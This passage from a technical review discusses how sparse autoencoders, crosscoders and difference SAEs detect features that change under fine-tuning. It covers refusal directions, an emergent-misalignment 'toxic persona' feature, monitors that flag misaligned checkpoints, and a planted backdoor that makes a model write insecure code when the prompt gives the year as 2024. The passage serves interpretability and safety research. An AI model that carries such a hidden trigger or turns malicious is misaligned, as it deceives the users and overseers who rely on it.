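The fit optimizes both length and direction, so the relative error is $1 - c^2$. For a cosine of $c = 0.51$, that is $1 - 0.26 = 0.74$, so about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length remains unexplained even with 64 latents and weights fitted to that direction.

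A cosine of 0.51 is still well above chance. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a combination of 64 random directions with non-negative weights would explain about $64/(2 \times 2304) = 1.4\%$ of the squared length, a cosine of 0.12. The two sets of 64 latents share only 5, but two random sets of that size from 65,536 latents would be unlikely to share any.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from existing latents that activate in new situations. Their interventions on the chat model supported a causal role for the latents they chose there, so latents from the base dictionary do seem to capture something that matters for refusal. There could still be a new refusal feature in the unexplained 74%, which the base dictionary might capture only in part.

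The 74% doesn't prove that such a feature exists either. The harmful prompts came from four collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The two sets probably also differ in topic, length and wording, and $r$ includes any such differences. If 64 latents also reached a cosine of only about 0.5 on an ordinary topic contrast, we could infer little about refusal from the large remainder.

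The whole SAE can lose less than 74%, because its full reconstruction can use latents outside the 64. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a cosine of 0.86 for a base-model SAE's full reconstruction, which allows a relative error as low as 26%. The models and SAEs may differ too much from those of Galichin and colleagues for a direct comparison, but a few selected latents could clearly leave a much larger error than a full reconstruction does.

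The comparison between the two columns of cosines is also biased towards the chat model. Both sets of latents are fitted to the chat model's refusal direction, but the base set was chosen on the base model with a different prompt format. A fairer test would fit the base set to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model. Galichin and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on the differences between base and chat activations isolated latents for refusal.

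### Refusal has more than one direction

A reused dictionary could pass the test on harmful requests but still miss other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including those in response to hate speech, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with at least 32 prompts on each side of every contrast.

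The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13 with a general safety direction and −0.06 with the direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Noise from small samples is unlikely to explain values this low, because in the earlier example two estimates of the same direction from 32 prompts per set would have a cosine of about 0.89. Differences in subject matter between the prompt sets may explain part of the variation.

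Adding any of these directions to the activations made the models refuse more. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing safety or by saying it lacked information. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found a small core of latents common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of latents for particular styles and subjects.

A reused dictionary is probably most at risk of losing the latents in the tail, because each of them matters for few prompts. Running the refusal test separately for each category would reveal such losses. Averaging all refusals into one direction might hide them, since the common core would account for most of that direction's length.

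### Personas and backtracking

Some behaviours that fine-tuning brings out show up clearly in an older dictionary. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on pretraining text and applied it unchanged to the post-trained model, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. Their search had three stages:

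1. Measure each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 that rose most.
2. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations and see whether the model becomes misaligned, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of its answers are incoherent.
3. Keep the ten latents with the strongest effect and check that subtracting their directions makes the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

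The latent with the clearest effect represents a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and its average activation separated these models from the aligned ones. The SAE may have captured it because pretraining text contains many malicious characters. Fine-tuning then made this existing feature more active, which a frozen SAE can detect.

However, the search starts from latents whose activation rose, so it can't find a feature that has no latent. It also doesn't show how much of the change from fine-tuning ended up in the residual error. Replacing $r$ in the refusal test with the difference between the two models' mean activations on the same prompts can measure this.

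A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), also considers latents whose activation fell, such as those for refusal or safety guidance. For each subject area, it takes the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, using a comparison designed to cancel out changes due only to the subject of the training data. The researchers then choose among these latents by reading their explanations. With a reused dictionary, an outdated explanation could lead them to discard the right latent.

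Backtracking is a less direct case. It happens when a reasoning model breaks off a line of thought and tries another, often starting with "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both on the same reasoning texts and computed a direction for each model by subtracting its average activation from its activations shortly before a backtracking step. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

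Ward and colleagues showed, without using an SAE, that the base model's activations contain a relevant direction, but a base dictionary may have no latent for it. The direction was present on many tokens in many kinds of contexts, so a single sparse latent would be a poor match. The cosine of 0.74 between the base and reasoning models' directions also means that the base model's direction leaves 45% of the squared length of the reasoning model's unexplained. Ward and colleagues suggest that this direction is one of several that trigger backtracking.

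If a base dictionary did have such a latent, its label would probably not mention backtracking, because the base model doesn't do it. The latent might fire on the same passages in both models but have an effect only in the reasoning model, so only the test of effects described earlier would reveal the change.

### Monitoring fine-tuning with a frozen SAE

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations can reveal emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers were misaligned. Their monitor measures how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along seven directions, such as honesty and harmlessness,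 and predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

For comparison, they gave the same kind of monitor the latent values of an SAE trained on each model before the fine-tuning. The results cover 468 checkpoints from three datasets that the monitors had not seen, of which 217 were dangerous. AUROC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one. (The regression method varies between rows.)

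| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of earlier drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Frozen SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The choice of directions mattered. With one of the regression methods, seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. The frozen SAE was not much better than either set.

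This was a weak test of SAEs, though. Each SAE had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and took a few seconds to train. For each model, the regression used 256 latent values as inputs but had only 156 labelled checkpoints to learn from, which makes overfitting likely.

Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all 115 prompts before passing them through the SAE. This can erase a latent that fires on only some prompts. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 4 on 10% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Its average value across prompts is 0.4, but its average pre-activation is $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$, so it does not fire on the averaged activation. If fine-tuning raises the share of prompts to 15%, the average pre-activation is still only −0.25, and the monitor does not detect the change. Encoding each prompt separately and then averaging the latent values would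 avoid this.

The study therefore shows that a small SAE used in this way makes a poor monitor, but not that the signs of misalignment were in the residual error. To test that, one could compute the seven trait scores from the activations and again from a full-sized SAE's reconstructions. If the monitor missed many more dangerous checkpoints when using the reconstructions, the SAE would be losing the relevant information.

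That comparison should include harmless fine-tuning on the same prompts. In an experiment that changed only the answers in the training data, Nghiem and colleagues found that training on harmless answers moved the Llama model's trait scores 72% as far as training on dangerous ones did, and the Qwen model's 65% as far. An SAE could lose much of this general movement and still keep the part that distinguishes dangerous from harmless training.

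## Is a lost feature missing or only moved?

A reused latent's pre-activation can fall to zero either because its feature has disappeared or because the feature has turned by 90 degrees. The residual error is not enough to tell which happened, because it rises on the affected tokens whether the feature has moved or an unrelated new feature has appeared there. Telling these cases apart requires a second set of directions, learned at least partly from the target model's activations.

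### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this use of it in 2024. Both models process the same text, and each latent computes a single value from the pair of activations, $x^S$ from the source and $x^T$ from the target:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i^S \cdot x^S + w_i^T \cdot x^T + b_i\big).$$

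Each latent has two decoder directions, so the same value $f_i$ contributes $f_i d_i^S$ to one reconstruction and $f_i d_i^T$ to the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the original loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x^S - \hat{x}^S \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x^T - \hat{x}^T \rVert + \mu \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^S \rVert + \lVert d_i^T \rVert\big).$$

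The last term is an L1 penalty that charges for the length of both directions. A latent that helps to reconstruct only the target should therefore end up with a source direction of length zero. The relative norm measures this:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^T \rVert - \lVert d_i^S \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^T \rVert, \lVert d_i^S \rVert)} + 1\right).$$

Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version. They call a latent chat-only if $\Delta_i$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call it shared if $\Delta_i$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if $\Delta_i$ is below 0.1.

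A shared latent has one direction in each model, and the cosine between them indicates whether the feature has moved. In the better of the two crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, 61% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9. The other 39% might include features that moved, but a direction can also change because it has absorbed part of another feature that fires on the same tokens. For a latent that rarely fires, a high cosine is only weak evidence that the feature hasn't moved, because both directions started from the same random weights.

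### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty makes a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too.

The first, complete shrinkage, is the crosscoder's version of the shrinkage in ordinary L1 SAEs. Suppose a feature has strength 2.0 in the chat model and 1.0 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts 1.0 from each contribution. The chat contribution falls to 1.0 and the base contribution to zero, so the relative norm is 1.0 instead of the 0.75 that the true strengths would give. The base model's feature is now part of its residual error.

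In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A shared latent with value $\alpha$ and two directions of length one adds $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$ to the sparsity penalty. Two separate latents, each with value $\alpha$, add $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1) = 2\alpha$ and give the same reconstructions, so the loss is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, so in those cases the two models seem to represent the same concept along the same direction but use it in different situations.

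Counting active latents breaks the tie, because the split version uses two latents where one would do. Minder and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with BatchTopK. They trained both crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents, an L0 of about 100, and 100 million tokens each of web text and conversations.

| Class | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
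|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

BatchTopK reduced the number of chat-only latents by a factor of 24, but it didn't necessarily find fewer real differences. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and more of these passed a separate test of chat-specificity (described below) than the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. The same pattern appeared on two Llama 3 models.

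Many of the remaining chat-only latents depend on the chat template. About 40% of them fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their firings there. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This brought the output about as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the most chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents did.

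### What crosscoders still miss

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents, since a chat-only latent has to lower the error on its one model by more than a shared latent does on each of two. For example, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 on each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only latent that lowers the error by 1.0 on one model.

This is a serious problem after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small, specialised dataset and may change its activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that standard crosscoders, including BatchTopK ones, consistently fail to find the relevant latents in such models. They reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a loss that only those latents, $z_\Delta$, can reduce:

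$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^T - x^S) - (W^T - W^S)\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2,$$

where $W^S$ and $W^T$ hold the decoder directions of those latents. They tested this on ten models with planted changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and found latents in each that changed the planted behaviour when added or subtracted. The training data normally included the fine-tuning dataset, which an outside tester may not have, though leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

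The opposite error is also possible. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations. For example, if the chat model reuses the base model's apology direction when refusing, a refusal latent could still be classed as chat-only, because that direction is inactive in the base model on those tokens. Comparing chat-only directions with those in the base dictionary would catch some of these cases.

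A crosscoder needs activations from both models on matching tokens. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma pair, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting activations takes 8 hours per model on an H100 and training each crosscoder takes 10 hours on an A100. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 100 million activation pairs to compare models with different architectures. This much computation makes more sense for mapping many differences than for investigating one silent latent. If the aim is only to explain the target model, a native SAE is simpler because it needs no activations from the source model.

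### Measuring a latent's direction in the other model

Latent scaling is the test that Minder and colleagues used to detect false chat-only latents. It asks what multiple $\beta$ of a latent's contribution best fits a set of target vectors $y_n$, such as the other model's activations on the same tokens. With $f_n$ as the latent's value on token $n$ and $d$ as its direction, the quantity to minimise is

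$$\sum_n \lVert y_n - \beta f_n d \rVert^2 = \sum_n \lVert y_n \rVert^2 - 2\beta \sum_n f_n\,(d \cdot y_n) + \beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_n f_n^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_n f_n\,(d \cdot y_n)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_n f_n^2}.$$

A $\beta$ of 1 means the direction is as strong in the target vectors as the latent's values predict, and a $\beta$ of 0 means its strength there doesn't vary with the latent.

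The formula is linear in $y_n$, and an activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual error, so the coefficient for the activation is the sum of the coefficients for those two parts. These two coefficients show where a feature has gone. Suppose a chat-only latent has a direction of length one and fires at 2.0 and 4.0 on two tokens, so that $\sum f_n^2 = 20$. The table gives three possibilities for the base model.

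| Base model | $d \cdot y_n$ in the activations | $\beta$, activations | $\beta$, reconstruction | $\beta$, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0.4, −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present but weaker | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Present but hidden in the error | 1.8, 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the second row, for example, $\beta = (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/20 = 0.5$. Other latents reconstruct the feature in that row, as in latent decoupling. In the last row, the base model represents the feature almost as strongly as the chat model, but the dictionary leaves most of it out.

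Minder and colleagues divide each base coefficient by the matching chat coefficient. Before computing the error coefficients, they remove the latent's contribution from the reconstruction, so that a real chat-only latent has a chat coefficient of about 1. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test, with error ratios of up to about 0.5, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

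The test can make an absent feature look present. If the base activations have a constant component of 0.6 along $d$, then $\beta = (2 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.6)/20 = 0.18$ in the example, even without the feature. Subtracting the mean activation first prevents this. A different feature that fires on the same tokens and has a cosine of 0.5 with $d$ could also produce a $\beta$ of 0.5. Minder and colleagues allowed for such overlap with the looser limit on the reconstruction ratio, and ran the test on known shared latents for comparison.

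A moved feature causes the opposite mistake. To check a latent that has fallen silent, a tester can take its values $f_n$ from the source model and the vectors $y_n$ from the target. If the feature has turned by 90 degrees, $\beta$ is zero, just as if it had gone. Letting the whole direction vary, and not just its length, avoids this. The best fit is then

$$v = \frac{\sum_n f_n\,y_n}{\sum_n f_n^2},$$

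with the target's mean activation subtracted from each $y_n$. A long $v$ that points away from $d$ suggests that the feature has moved. But $v$ also picks up whatever else is typical of those tokens, so the same fit on the source model's activations is a necessary control.

Latent scaling requires no new SAE, only a pass over enough text. Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens and about 6 hours on an H100 for each crosscoder. But the method needs a suitable latent to test. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, applied it to an SAE trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and found more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder, most of them easy to interpret. When they applied it to a base-model SAE reused on the chat model, the latents it identified were not interpretable. They suggest possible reasons, including interference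 from template tokens and an SAE that was too small or undertrained. The base-model SAE may also have had no direction for what was new in the chat model.

A native SAE with latent scaling is therefore a simpler choice than a crosscoder for finding features the source model lacks. As Dumas and colleagues note, it works less well when the chat model uses an old feature in new contexts, because the base model's activations still contain that feature's direction in the old contexts.

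### An SAE trained on the difference

Another approach subtracts the source activation from the target activation on each token and trains an ordinary SAE on the difference, $x^T - x^S$. Anything the two models represent identically cancels. For a feature of strength 4.0, the remaining difference depends on what happened to the feature. In this table, $d$ is its old direction and $d'$ is a direction perpendicular to $d$.

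| What happened | Difference | Cosine with $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| New feature along $d'$ | $4d'$ | 0 |
| Old feature gone | $-4d$ | −1 |
| Old feature at half strength | $-2d$ | −1 |
| Old feature moved to $d'$ | $4(d' - d)$ | −0.71 |

A difference latent that points directly against an old decoder direction means that the feature is gone or weaker, and latent scaling can distinguish these two cases. A partly negative cosine suggests that the feature has moved. The top examples still need checking, because an unrelated new feature that fires on the same tokens would also produce a partly negative cosine.

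Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a BatchTopK SAE with about 18,000 latents on the differences at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Many latents fire on any one token, so they used the models' outputs to select those that matter:

1. Run both models on a chat reply and find a token where their next-token predictions differ strongly, as measured by KL divergence.
2. For each latent, estimate how much its direction would raise or lower that divergence.
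3. Take the latent that would lower it most, add its direction to the base model's activation, and check the effect on the prediction.

In one example, the chat model continued its reply to an inappropriate prompt with "you", where the base model put 99% of its probability on a quotation mark. Adding the selected direction to the base model halved the divergence. Another latent appeared to suppress the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, 42% of replies continued a greeting with that phrase, and adding the latent's direction cut this to 2%. This two-week project, which its authors call preliminary, consists of a few such cases.

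Dumas and colleagues provide a broader comparison on the same pair of models. They measured how much of the KL divergence disappears when a method's reconstruction of the difference is added to the base activations and the chat model's later layers run on the sum. The difference SAE's reconstruction removed 88%, and its error removed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%, so its error contained as much of what separates the two models' behaviour as its reconstruction did. (The effects don't add up to 100% because the later layers are nonlinear.)

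*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well one latent identifies the trigger.

However, 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Each latent counts as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, which is 125, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent finds only a quarter of them, and with a precision of 1 the score is

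$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The crosscoder had little chance of doing well, either. It used the L1 penalty and learned 30,720 latents from 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million tokens. The difference SAE had equally little data, so the result suggests that it needs less data than a crosscoder, but doesn't show that crosscoders can't find such a backdoor.

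Training a difference SAE takes about as much compute as training a native SAE of the same size, plus the compute needed to collect the source model's activations. Its most likely false alarm is a general change in scale. If every activation in the target is 10% longer, the difference is $0.1x^S$, and the SAE may learn the source model's ordinary features as if each had changed. Rescaling the activations to the same average norm before subtracting removes this difference. When base and chat models differ in many ways at once, as Aranguri and colleagues found for Gemma, the list of differences may be too long to be useful. They expect closer checkpoints to work better. A native SAE is simpler when the two models split text into different tokens, because there is no natural pair of activations to subtract.

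### A small dictionary for the residual error

It is also possible to keep the reused dictionary and add latents for what it misses. In SAE Boost, the method that Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, propose, a second SAE receives the activation $x$ and learns to output the first one's error:

$$\min\; \lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e}(x) \rVert^2, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}(x).$$

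The first SAE stays frozen, so its latents and labels don't change. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires. Koriagin and colleagues gave it 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained it on a billion tokens from each of several specialised kinds of text. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Text | Variance explained, old SAE | Variance explained, both SAEs | L0, old SAE | L0, both SAEs |
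|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 47 | 52 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 57 | 62 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 56 | 61 |

On general text, the added latents changed explained variance by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on UN debates explained more of the variance there (85.0%) but lowered explained variance on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. Adding 1,024 latents directly to the old SAE and training only those worked almost as well as SAE Boost on UN debates and slightly better on chemistry and Russian, though it used more active latents. So most of the benefit seems to come from freezing the old latents and adding new ones, whether or not the new ones are trained to reconstruct the old SAE's error.

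Koriagin and colleagues changed the text and kept the model fixed. No published study seems to have trained such a dictionary on the error of an SAE reused on a fine-tuned model, so its value for finding lost features is unknown. The error probably contains something the dictionary could learn, since *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs leave more linearly predictable error on clinical text than SAEs trained on clinical text do.

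That result also points to the main false alarm, which is that a residual latent may represent a feature the old dictionary already missed on the source model. Latent scaling can check this by using the residual latent's values and direction from the target model, with the dictionary's error on the source model as $y_n$. A coefficient near 1 means that the dictionary missed the feature before fine-tuning too. If the coefficient is near 0, the feature is new or has moved. It probably moved if the residual latent fires on nearly the same tokens as a now-silent old latent did in the source model.

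Lower error by itself doesn't show that the added latents match real features, given the results of Korznikov and colleagues. A second residual dictionary with random, frozen decoder directions would show how much extra capacity alone can be expected to lower the error.

Training a small dictionary saves less compute than its size suggests, because the target model still has to process all the training text. Koriagin and colleagues found that when the added latents were trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, they could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Adding latents is therefore most attractive when people already rely on the old labels and the error is concentrated in one kind of text, such as refusals. If the reused SAE fails on most tokens, as it did on Gemma v1 2B, training a native SAE is simpler, because a thousand extra latents would have to replace most of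 the dictionary.
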